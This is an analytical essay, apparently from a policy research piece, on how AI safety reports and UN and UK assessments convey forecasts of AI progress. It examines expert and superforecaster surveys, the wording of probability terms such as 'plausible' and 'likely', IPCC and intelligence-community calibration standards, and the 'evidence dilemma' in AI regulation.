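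The threshold is also higher than it sounds. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 11 million-fold in six years. Achieving the same growth in two years would require about 3,400-fold growth a year. Both groups of forecasters thought growth in physical compute was unlikely to speed up much. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 675-fold a year instead of threefold, which is nearly six times as many doublings. The fivefold and threefold rates are rough, and the threefold figure excludes gains made after pre-training. But someone who expected AI to triple the speed of algorithmic progress, a dramatic change by most standards, could still have given this event a low probability.

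| Median forecast | Experts (8) | Superforecasters (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Six years of progress in two, before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme social outcomes | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

In the style of the earlier safety reports, the first row might have read "some experts think a dramatic acceleration is possible, while others are sceptical". An official reading this would not have learned that both groups considered the event unlikely, or that the specialists' probability was more than twice the generalists', a gap of 12 percentage points.

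The second row is the most informative result, and Bengio and colleagues describe it imprecisely. They write that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" under the condition about month-long projects, but only the superforecasters' median did. The experts' median was already 20% and barely moved, so a reader of the safety report can't tell that the condition shrank the gap between the two groups from 12 points to 2.5. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration.

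The superforecasters' figures also suggest that they doubted AI would meet the month-long standard. A person who gives acceleration an 8% chance overall, and an 18% chance if AI meets the standard, can't consistently give AI more than a 44% chance of meeting it (8/18). The experts either thought AI would almost certainly meet the standard or thought that meeting it would make little difference. These inferences are loose, because medians taken across several people need not be consistent with each other, as one person's beliefs should be.

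Other conditions did less to bring the groups together. Neither group expected to learn much from AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, because many respondents already thought this would happen by 2027. The experts in the pilot thought acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

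The passage in the safety report also leaves out the pilot's widest split, which was over how acceleration would affect society. The four extreme outcomes included a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within a year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probabilities for these outcomes were at least 36 times the superforecasters'. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration, partly because they understood the assumption differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human level in all areas, while the superforecasters were split on this. Many superforecasters also expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

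With so few participants, the medians are unreliable. The median of ten answers is halfway between the fifth and the sixth, so if five superforecasters had said 1% and five had said 15%, the median would have been 8%, a figure that none of them gave. METR reports that participants differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions, so this is a real risk. Bengio and colleagues could have avoided it by printing all 18 answers, which would have fit on one line.

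### The survey behind the FrontierMath forecast

The institute's larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is much more reliable. It began in June 2025, and the same people answer five or six questions roughly once a month. The first three rounds included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also answered. Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser to the safety reports, is one of the survey's authors.

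Murphy and colleagues sought people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff who had worked on leading models. Of about 4,000 people in the sampling frame, 280 completed the survey, and others joined by routes such as recommendation. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, while staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. Reweighting the answers to correct for these and other differences hardly changed the main results. That is reassuring, but reweighting can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as greater interest in AI among people who find time for a 44-minute survey.

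Bengio and colleagues report from this survey that experts saw a 50% chance of AI scoring 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030, a level that AI passed in 2026. Each expert gave the score they thought AI had an even chance of exceeding. The median score for 2030 was 75% among experts and 50% among the public, and 23% of experts gave a score of 90% or more.

Bengio and colleagues also call the problems "undergraduate-level", while Murphy and colleagues compare them to problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. An official who read only the safety report would therefore have thought the experts were predicting a smaller achievement than they were.

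Bengio and colleagues also replaced a number with a word, writing that experts expect the deployment of driverless vehicles to be "limited" in 2030. The median forecast was that these vehicles would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips. Some officials and a taxi drivers' union would disagree about whether that share is limited.

Asking about several dates can also reveal disagreement about timing that a forecast for a single date would miss. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one forecaster expects driverless ride-hailing to double each year, from 2.2% in 2027 to 17.3% in 2030. His 2030 figure is close to the experts' median, but their median for 2027 was 7.3%, more than three times his. That difference would matter to a city that had to write its rules by 2027.

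Murphy and colleagues also measured whether the experts disagreed with each other or were individually unsure, which the safety reports seldom make clear. They combined everyone's forecasts into one distribution and divided its variance into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts.

Across all the questions that allowed this breakdown, uncertainty within individual forecasts made up 49% of the total spread and disagreement between experts made up 51%. So even if all the experts agreed on their average expectations, about half of the spread would remain.

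### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

The same survey included a question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, similar in form to the scenarios in the safety report. In the slow case, AI stays near its present level. In the rapid case, it can write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compress years of research into days or weeks. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

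According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the experts had answered a slightly different question, predicting what percentage of the panel would choose each description in 2030. The institute corrected its wording, and *Introducing LEAP* (2025) gives the 23% as the share of panellists who would say that AI most closely matched the rapid scenario.

The two figures can be far apart. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She thinks 80% of the panel would recognise it if it came, and 17% would choose "rapid" even if it hadn't. She should then predict a vote of 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 17%, or about 23%. Another expert, who gives rapid progress a 30% chance but expects the panel to set a stricter standard, could predict the same vote. Nobody can turn the 23% back into a probability without knowing how respondents expected the panel to behave. Some respondents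 may also have misread the question and given their own probability of rapid progress.

Background information in a question can matter as much as its wording. Before forecasting what share of American work hours would involve generative AI, respondents saw a current figure of 2%. A later version of the study behind that figure implied about 4%. Their median forecast for 2030 was 18%, which is nine times the figure they saw but about four times the revised one. They might have given higher forecasts if they had seen the 4% figure.

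### The 2026 surveys

From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated one of its first questions, which asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. Answers are given on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages include only people who answered both times, so the rise shows that individuals changed their minds and was not caused by a change in who was surveyed.

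Superforecasters expected AI to handle long software tasks sooner than experts did. Asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. In the pilot, the superforecasters had been the more sceptical group. The two studies asked about different things and used different experts, so it is not safe to assume that experts generally expect faster progress than superforecasters.

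These answers also imply a view on the pace of growth, though the institute does not present them that way. The 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months, in line with the long-run trend. Getting from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another 1.2 doublings. If that takes until 2030, each doubling after 2026 will take 29 to 39 months. The superforecasters' medians imply 10 to 20 months per doubling. The medians on the two questions may reflect different people, and some may have doubted that anyone would still be measuring long tasks properly. Still, these experts seem to have expected a marked slowdown, which readers would struggle to guess from the statement that there is "little expert consensus".

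The institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The much-quoted median date of 2050 assumes that the panel does reach this agreement before 2100. Someone with exactly these beliefs would therefore put the chance by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 50%), and the chance would reach 50% only some time between 2050 and 2065.

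The survey also had a question on when rapid AI progress would arrive, but the institute's published highlights do not include the answers.

### Forecasters' record on AI

Forecasters' errors on AI tests have mostly been underestimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three well-known benchmarks. It also describes a late-2025 survey, designed around the research feedback loop, in which the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

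The forecast did miss, but the test had only 15 problems, according to a comment beneath the post. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Each of the previous leaders had solved one, and between them they had solved three. The forecasts also varied more widely than the median shows, with a quarter of the superforecasters predicting at least 60% by 2030. The experts' median for the time horizon at the end of 2026 soon looked low too. On 8 May, before that survey had closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

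The record gives some support for thinking that the superforecasters' 8% was also too low, because people who keep underestimating AI probably give too little weight to fast progress in general. But a score can exceed the forecasts even if progress continues at its old rate, and the pilot was about progress three times as fast.

People also interpret test scores differently. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, but adds that the two views need not go together. Someone can expect scores to rise sharply and still think human-level AI is decades away, because they doubt that the tests measure what matters.

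Superforecasters' successes in geopolitics also don't show that they will be right about AI several years ahead. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of its 2022 tournament, lists the relationship between short-run and medium-run accuracy among the questions that should be easier to settle with answers due in 2030, after the pilot's deadline.

Superforecasters may not remain the standard for long. In a February 2026 summary, the institute wrote that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' own score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting, by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the full report gives a very different picture. The company maintains the list of superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer, but its complaint that a short summary left out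 details containing much of the meaning also applies to the safety report's account of the pilot.

### Numbers for acceleration but not for the scenarios

Bengio and colleagues do not explain why they give probabilities for a sharp acceleration but none for the four OECD scenarios that follow in the same chapter. This is probably because they were summarising existing research, and the pilot had produced a number while the OECD had declined to give one. It was reasonable to leave out the question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, because its definitions differed from the OECD's and critics had found the fault in its wording only weeks before the safety report's evidence cut-off.

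Acceleration does not seem better suited to numerical estimates than the scenarios were, since the pilot's outcome was also hard to check. No single test can compare very different models, so METR defined equal performance by the judgement of a hypothetical panel of experts, and some respondents still seem to have understood the terms differently. If 18 people's answers to that question were good enough to publish, a rough estimate for each scenario would have been too.

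Although the survey question was flawed, the answers suggest that these experts saw moderate progress as the most natural description of 2030. If the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow", that left 49% for "moderate", about as many as for the other two together. This 49% is an expected share of the panel, not a probability of moderate progress.

The institute could get a clearer answer by asking its panel to forecast the length of software tasks that AI will complete with a 50% success rate in mid-2030. The OECD has already given such lengths for its scenarios, so each forecaster's three percentiles would show which scenarios they considered plausible. Nobody would need to vote on what counts as rapid.

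## Hedged wording and how readers interpret it

Apart from a few collected forecasts, official assessments mostly describe the chance of a slowdown or an acceleration in words such as "plausible", "could" and "likely". This hedging often reflects the writers' real uncertainty. But an official has to turn each word into at least a rough probability before acting on it, and two officials may choose very different probabilities for the same word.

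Calibrated language reduces this problem by giving the words fixed meanings. A writer who uses it can call an event "likely" only if she thinks its probability falls within a published range. The IPCC and the American intelligence agencies have such vocabularies. Bengio and colleagues, Hobbs and colleagues and GO-Science use many of the same words without assigning them probability ranges.

### "Plausible", "could" and "may"

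In the executive summary of the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues write that "it is plausible that progress could" slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. "Could" already means only that something is possible, and "plausible" adds a second hedge. Someone who gives dramatic acceleration a 2% chance and someone who gives it a 90% chance could both agree with the sentence.

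The glossary has well over 100 entries, but none for "plausible", "likely" or "confidence". It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, so judging the risk from rapid progress requires a probability, which the sentence on pace does not give.

In everyday English, "plausible" is usually a little stronger than "possible". A coin could land heads 20 times in a row, but few people would call that plausible. GO-Science relies on a similar distinction when it writes that scenarios separate possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures. In this scheme a plausible future need not be probable, but GO-Science does not say where one category ends and the next begins. Its glossary entry for "futures" lists possible, probable and preferable futures, but not plausible ones. The word "plausible" appears in the glossary only under "hallucination", which GO-Science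 defines as AI output that is "fluent and plausible but factually incorrect".

Hobbs and colleagues come closest to showing what they mean by "plausible". They apply the word to all four OECD scenarios because the evidence cannot rule any of them out, so they seem to treat a scenario as plausible until the evidence excludes it. This is a low standard, under which a doctor would call a brain tumour a plausible cause of every headache until a scan came back clear.

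They also use "plausible" inconsistently. In an annex on their interviews, they report that experts expect slower progress in robotics, creativity and long-term planning, but that fast progress is "still plausible", so the word describes an outcome the experts don't expect. A few lines later, they call a mixture of general and specialised AI systems "a plausible outcome", which reads more like a best guess, so the two outcomes probably shouldn't be given the same probability.

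The United Nations panel uses "may" even more broadly. In its executive summary, the panel writes that AI-assisted screening of research papers "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60%" in some settings, where "may" expresses doubt about a past measurement. It also writes that AI agents "may lead to significant economic and scientific benefits" and that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". An official cannot tell whether the panel considers the catastrophe as probable as the benefits. The table of contents lists neither a glossary nor a note on uncertainty. The members' broad agreement applies to the document as a whole, so it doesn't show how confident they are in any one sentence.

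### "Likely" and "cannot rule out"

"Likely" is a stronger claim than "plausible", since most people take it to mean at least a better-than-even chance. Bengio and colleagues use "likely" for the inputs to AI progress. For example, they write that energy bottlenecks "will likely not" hold back compute before 2030. They also write in the introduction that most experts expect AI to continue to improve. But they describe the overall pace only as "plausible". They may have had good reason, because a result that depends on several likely conditions can itself be unlikely. If energy, chips and investment each had an independent 75% chance of being sufficient, the chance that all three would be is 0.75³, or about 42%. Readers can't do this calculation with the published text because it gives no number for "likely".

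GO-Science declines to estimate likelihoods, but it writes that by 2030 AI systems "will likely operate even more autonomously" and that systems close to human level are likely to emerge in certain strategic domains within a few years.

GO-Science writes its scenarios in the present tense with few hedges, but in the outlooks to 2040 it writes that many things "will likely" happen. In the Take-Off outlook, for example, job losses will likely continue to grow, but this assumes that Take-Off has already occurred. An official who copies the sentence into a briefing without naming the scenario turns a conditional statement into a forecast.

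"Cannot rule out" differs from these phrases because it describes what is known about an event rather than the event itself. The less people know, the more outcomes they cannot rule out. The phrase can still be useful when people have agreed on how to respond to it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies were in effect requiring evidence of safety, so being unable to rule out the danger was enough reason to add safeguards. In the dispute over the pace of capability growth, the phrase does not point to a definite response, because nobody can rule out either a stall or an explosion in capabilities, and the two call for different preparations.

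The safety report gives a better caveat at the start of its chapter on risks, where it states that including something "does not necessarily imply a risk is likely, severe, or requires policy action". A similar caveat beside the four OECD scenarios would have shown readers how little "plausible" was meant to imply.

### The IPCC's separate ratings for evidence and agreement

Climate scientists struggled with the same words for years before settling on the current rules. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out two scales, which the IPCC kept for its sixth assessment.

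The first scale measures confidence, meaning how far the authors trust a finding. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and separately rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Confidence is separate from probability, so an author can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

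The second scale, likelihood, expresses the probability of an event or result. "Likely" means 66–100%, "very likely" 90–100% and "virtually certain" 99–100%, with matching terms for improbable outcomes. The ranges overlap, so everything that is very likely is also likely.

Several of the accompanying rules would have changed how the AI assessments describe the dispute over pace:

- Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. If they do not know, they have to rate the evidence and agreement instead.
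- Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those two ratings and give no confidence level.
- If one finding depends on another, they judge the cause and the effect separately.
- They have to give a traceable account, which explains in the chapter how they got from the evidence to the rating.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest asking each author to write down their own judgement before the discussion. This would suit the safety report, where the writers know each other's published positions, and it would give the Chair a private record of how much they disagreed.

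The separate rating for evidence is the most useful part for AI assessments. The 2026 safety report's phrase "little expert consensus" covers only agreement. A rating for evidence beside it would have shown readers whether the experts also lacked data.

But the rating for agreement is crude. Like "some experts", it gives neither names nor the size of each camp.

### ICD 203 and dissent among intelligence agencies

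In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had worked on the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Contributors to an AI assessment could easily agree on the word "plausible" while having similarly different probabilities in mind.

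The agencies took more than 50 years to adopt a common standard. According to a short paper from the National Intelligence University, their estimates in the early 2000s, including the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, increasingly stated confidence levels without clearly defining them. Adding "moderate confidence" to an AI report would therefore not be enough by itself, because an undefined rating can look rigorous while giving readers very little information.

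The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, first issued its *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203) in 2007 and revised them in 2015. The standards give seven bands of probability. Unlike the IPCC's bands, these do not overlap, and the same word can refer to different probabilities in the two systems.

| Chance of the event | IPCC's standard term | ICD 203 term |
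|---|---|---|
| 3% | Very unlikely | Almost no chance |
| 15% | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 40% | About as likely as not | Unlikely |
| 60% | About as likely as not | Likely |
| 85% | Likely | Very likely |
| 97% | Very likely | Almost certain |

Defence ministries and climate departments follow different conventions for the word "likely". Officials from both read AI assessments, so writers can't rely on either convention unless they state it in the assessment.

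ICD 203 also tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Analysts must consider alternative explanations and name indicators that would make an alternative more or less likely. If two agencies differ significantly, analysts must tell readers about the difference.

The 2002 Iraq estimate was flawed, but it shows how such a dissent can help readers. The State Department's intelligence bureau objected under its own name that the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and it gave its reasons. Readers could see who disagreed, on which point and why. Inspectors later found that Iraq had not been rebuilding the programme, so readers could also check who had been right. The dissent did not stop the war, so recording disagreement well does not guarantee that anyone will act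 on it.

An agency has a settled view and an official who can sign for it, whereas the safety report's hundred or so contributors are individuals. The rule about indicators would still be easy to apply to the report. Bengio and colleagues recommend watching real-world task evaluations and the rate of algorithmic innovation, but they do not say what result would make acceleration more likely, or by how much.

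### A sentence about acceleration in IPCC form

The 2026 sentence ends with the claim that progress could "accelerate dramatically (e.g. if AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself)". To put this claim into IPCC form, the writers would have to make several judgements that the original wording lets them avoid.

| Part of the claim | Judgement the writers would have to add | Material they had |
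|---|---|---|
| "Accelerate dramatically" | A measure of progress, a threshold and a minimum duration | Time horizons and benchmark scores |
| "If AI systems begin to speed up AI research" | How much of the research AI has to do | Results on short research engineering tasks |
| Evidence | Limited, medium or robust | Their own remark that empirical understanding of the feedback loop is minimal |
| Agreement | Low, medium or high | Their own remark that experts disagree |
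| Likelihood | A probability, if the evidence supports one | A pilot study with 18 forecasters |

The condition is the hardest part to interpret. Developers already use AI to write code, which has begun to speed up some research, so on a literal reading the condition is met and the sentence adds little. The intended condition is presumably much closer to full automation.

One possible version, with an illustrative threshold, is "If AI systems come to do most AI research without human help, capability growth could at least double in speed for a year or more before the end of 2030 (limited evidence, low agreement)." The writers would need a second rating for whether AI will do most of the research by then.

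This version still gives no probability, which is correct under the rules of Mastrandrea and colleagues. They expect high or very high confidence before anyone states a likelihood, and a pilot with 18 people would not provide that. Applied strictly, the IPCC's system would label much of the dispute over pace "limited evidence, low agreement". That label is more informative than "plausible", but a finance ministry could not work out from it how much to spend.

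Suppose, however, that a formal survey gave the writers enough confidence to go further. They might put the chance that AI does most AI research in time at 30%, the chance of acceleration if it does at 60%, and the chance of acceleration otherwise at 5%. The overall probability is then

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215, or roughly 20%.

An assessment could use wording such as "A rapid acceleration in AI capabilities is unlikely (about 20%), but becomes about as likely as not (about 60%) if AI systems come to do most AI research." These figures are invented, but they show how critics could challenge each estimate separately. Someone who doubted that AI systems would come to do most AI research would lower the assumed 30% chance of that happening, while someone who expected chip shortages to slow progress afterwards would lower the 60%.

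The number in brackets matters as much as the word. On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" covers probabilities from 0% to 33%, and a busy minister might read only the word. "Unlikely" could therefore describe a one-in-five chance, which would justify substantial preparation for a change this large. For the same reason, the IPCC's guidance encourages authors to describe the tails of a distribution, where the improbable but serious outcomes are.

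### How people read probability words

Psychologists have tested how well such vocabularies work. Their results are only a rough guide to how officials read AI assessments, because most participants were members of the public and none of the experiments below used sentences from an AI assessment.

In 2009 David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por published an experiment in *Psychological Science* in which 223 volunteers read sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probabilities they thought were intended. Their answers were too close to 50%, lower than the IPCC intended for "very likely" and higher for "very unlikely". The answers also varied with the volunteers' politics and beliefs about climate change. When the researchers put the numerical range beside the phrase, the answers moved closer to the official meaning and varied less between volunteers.

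Budescu and other colleagues repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages, with more than 10,000 people, and published the results in *Nature Climate Change* in 2014. The drift towards 50% appeared across the samples, and adding the numbers reduced it, as before. The problem is therefore unlikely to come from English or American politics.

Readers interpret probability terms much more accurately when the numerical range appears next to the word. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people in *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers* (2019). Without any guidance, participants' readings matched the official meaning 32% of the time on average, compared with 66% when the range followed the word in brackets. A link to the full table, or a note that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, did not help substantially. AI assessments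 that adopted calibrated language but put the definitions in a glossary would probably lose most of the benefit.

Even when the sentence stated what the hedging word meant, only 66% of readings were correct. Some readers evidently trust their own sense of a word over the writer's.

Unlike the terms tested in these experiments, "could" has no official meaning. Research on the related verb "can" suggests that readers may think an outcome is more probable than the writer meant. In *It can become 5 °C warmer*, Karl Halvor Teigen, Petra Filkuková and Sigrid Hohle (2018) showed people graphs and statements about warming and sea-level rise in five experiments. Participants tended to use "can" for the highest values in a distribution, which were also improbable, but they believed that an outcome that "can" happen had a substantial chance of happening.

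If "could" works in the same way, readers of the 2026 executive summary may overestimate the chance of both a plateau and a dramatic acceleration. They may also read "unlikely" differently for a lost month of progress than for a loss of control over AI. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that people interpret likelihood terms differently depending on how serious the consequences are.

### Ranges, disagreement and trust

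Readers also interpret numerical ranges differently. In three studies reported in *At Home on the Range?*, Nathan Dieckmann, Ellen Peters and Robin Gregory (2015) found that some participants thought all the values in a range were about equally likely, while others pictured a peak in probability near the middle. People who were better with numbers more often pictured a peak. Giving a best estimate also made people more likely to picture one, and simple graphs reduced the differences between readers.

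Either guess would mislead an official about the two- to sixfold range for algorithmic efficiency, because its central estimate lies well below the middle.

Dieckmann and colleagues found in *Seeing What You Want to See* (2017) that imprecise ranges give people more room to read their existing views into the evidence. This is very likely true of AI too, where officials who want to regulate and those who want to wait can each find support in a range from stagnation to superhuman performance.

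In *Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (2017), Dieckmann, Branden Johnson and colleagues surveyed Americans about expert disputes over 56 forecasts from seven fields. People with little education, or who said they knew little about the topic, tended to blame the experts' incompetence. People who said they knew more tended to blame bias from money or ideology. People with more education and cognitive ability were the most likely to think the subject was complex or partly random.

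A sentence such as "some experts expect a plateau, while others expect acceleration" leaves readers to guess why the experts disagree. In AI, it is especially tempting to attribute the disagreement to self-interest, because many prominent experts work for companies whose value depends on rapid progress. Sometimes that explanation will be correct. But if an assessment explains that the experts differ mainly over whether experiments or coding limit the speed of research, readers have less need to speculate about motives.

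Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that admitting uncertainty only slightly reduced people's trust in numbers and their source, although writers often worry that it will lose them the public's trust. Their five experiments, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2020, involved 5,780 people, and one ran on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as unemployment and global warming. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and some read that the true value could be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed when figures were uncertain, and their trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

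Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found a similar pattern in their 2020 review of experiments, published in *Public Understanding of Science*. They treated disagreement among scientists as a separate kind of uncertainty from measurement error or gaps in knowledge. Error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or no effect on readers, but disagreement often had negative effects, such as reducing belief in the findings or trust in the people reporting them.

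These results suggest that AI assessments often express uncertainty in the form that reduces readers' trust more. The phrase "experts disagree" uses words instead of numbers and reports disagreement. A chart of individual forecasts would show the same disagreement in numbers, but it is unclear whether readers would respond to the numbers or to the disagreement. Readers' understanding also matters, and if specialists really are split, a reader who trusts the assessment a little less may have understood it correctly.

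### Experiments with officials

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser gave hypothetical decisions to about 200 national security professionals at the National War College in Washington. The accompanying assessments expressed the chances either in words or in numbers. Participants who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. This contradicts the common fear that numbers make decision-makers reckless by giving them a false sense of certainty.

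In the same article, using numbers made participants more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, especially those who estimated badly. Numbers therefore seem riskier for writers than for readers. A secretariat that wanted to add them would have a reason to train its writers first, or to use forecasters whose accuracy had been checked.

Officials can also respond to forecasts differently from the public. At the 2015 climate summit in Paris, Valentina Bosetti and colleagues tested how negotiators and other policymakers revised their expectations of warming after seeing forecasts from climate models (*Nature Climate Change*, 2017). The policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own prior beliefs, but moved further toward the forecasts when they saw the individual models' estimates as well as the statistical range. Business students who did the same task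 moved closer to the forecasts than the policymakers did, and the format made no difference to them.

If AI policymakers are as slow to change their views as climate negotiators were, just telling them that everything from a plateau to an explosion is plausible probably won't change their minds. Showing them the separate forecasts might do more. But the climate negotiators had spent years forming their views, and an official who is new to AI may have weaker ones.

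### How four summaries treated the 2026 sentence

Many officials will learn about the safety report only from someone else's summary. Four short summaries of the 2026 edition, by a government department, two law firms and a trade publication, show what can happen to the sentence on pace. They are not a random sample, and four is too few to be representative.

| Summary | Paths it mentions | Keeps "plausible"? | Reasons it gives |
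|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Industry, Science and Resources (Australia) | Slow or plateau, continue, accelerate | No | None |
| Wiggin | Slow or plateau, continue, accelerate | Yes | For a slowdown and an acceleration |
| Computer Weekly | Plateau, slow, remain steady, accelerate | Yes | For a slowdown only |
| Inside Privacy | None | No | None |

Every summary that mentioned the future pace of progress kept all of the possible paths, and none presented one path as a prediction. The summaries preserved the hedges and reasons less reliably.

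On its page about the report, last updated in June 2026, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources writes that "AI could slow or plateau", continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. The page leaves out the report's phrase "it is plausible that", but this loses almost nothing because the phrase had no defined meaning. It also leaves out the report's reasons, which matters more because officials could have watched for the shortages of data or energy that might cause a slowdown, or the automated research that might cause an acceleration.

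The department then adds that the uncertainty highlights a need for developers, researchers and policymakers to adopt appropriate risk management, although it notes earlier on the same page that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. The department is entitled to this mild conclusion, but it is drawing an argument for action from a sentence, two lines earlier, that gave no path more weight than another.

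*International AI Safety Report published*, by the London law firm Wiggin, quotes the sentence in full. This is the most accurate of the four and took the least effort, which suggests that wording in an executive summary has a fair chance of reaching other readers intact. If the sentence had included a probability in brackets, the quotation would probably have included it too.

Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* uses a different sentence, from the report's conclusion, where Bengio and colleagues list four paths instead of three because they separate a plateau from a slowdown. The article explains that limits on energy, data and chips could slow progress, but gives no cause for acceleration. This imbalance began in the conclusion, where Bengio and colleagues mention technical limits but write only that progress might accelerate "in ways that are difficult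 to anticipate", although their executive summary names automated AI research as a possible cause. A reader of the article could reasonably take acceleration to be speculation, since only the slowdown is explained.

Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, has a heading about what AI can do and how its capabilities might change, but the text beneath it covers only what AI can do. This may be sensible for lawyers advising clients on present rules, but their readers do not learn that the pace of future change is in dispute.

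None of the four mentioned the forecasts of a sharp acceleration or the remark that there is little expert consensus, neither of which is in the executive summary.

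## The evidence dilemma: acting before the evidence arrives

Officials who read that AI progress could plausibly stall or accelerate still have to decide whether to regulate now or wait for strong evidence. The safety reports and the United Nations panel call this choice an "evidence dilemma", because acting early risks bad policy and waiting risks serious harm.

The evidence dilemma frames a dispute among experts as a decision that officials recognise. However, none of the published versions gives a probability of rapid progress or compares the harm from a bad law with the harm from a late one.

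### How the wording changed

| Text | Danger of acting early | Danger of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 safety report, key findings | Measures may be ineffective or unnecessary | Society may be unprepared, or mitigation may be impossible |
| 2026 safety report, executive summary | Ineffective measures may become entrenched | Society may be vulnerable to serious harm |
| 2026 safety report, introduction | Measures may be ineffective or even harmful | Societies may be vulnerable to potential risks |
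| UN report, section on governance | Decisions rest on too little science | It may be too late to intervene |
| UN panel's web page | None mentioned | It may be too late to act on the evidence |

In the 2025 edition, Bengio linked both dangers to the pace of progress. Waiting could make mitigation impossible "if sudden leaps in AI capabilities" occurred, while early measures could prove unnecessary if progress were slow. He gave the example of students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. He wrote that the faster a risk emerges, the harder it is to manage after the fact and the more valuable preparation becomes.

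Bengio and colleagues dropped the mention of sudden leaps and unnecessary measures from the 2026 versions. Those versions still start from AI's rapid improvement, but they make it harder to see that the dilemma weakens if progress slows.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the danger of waiting in stronger terms than its source does. It writes that governments must either decide now with too little scientific grounding or wait for evidence, when it might be "too late to intervene". For this it cites the 2026 safety report, where the corresponding passages say only that waiting could leave society vulnerable. The panel's web page omits the danger of acting early, which turns the dilemma into an argument for acting.

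Elsewhere in the same report, the panel lists ways to gather evidence faster, such as testing AI in realistic environments and monitoring it after release, and then calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". If those methods work, the evidence could arrive in time to inform decisions.

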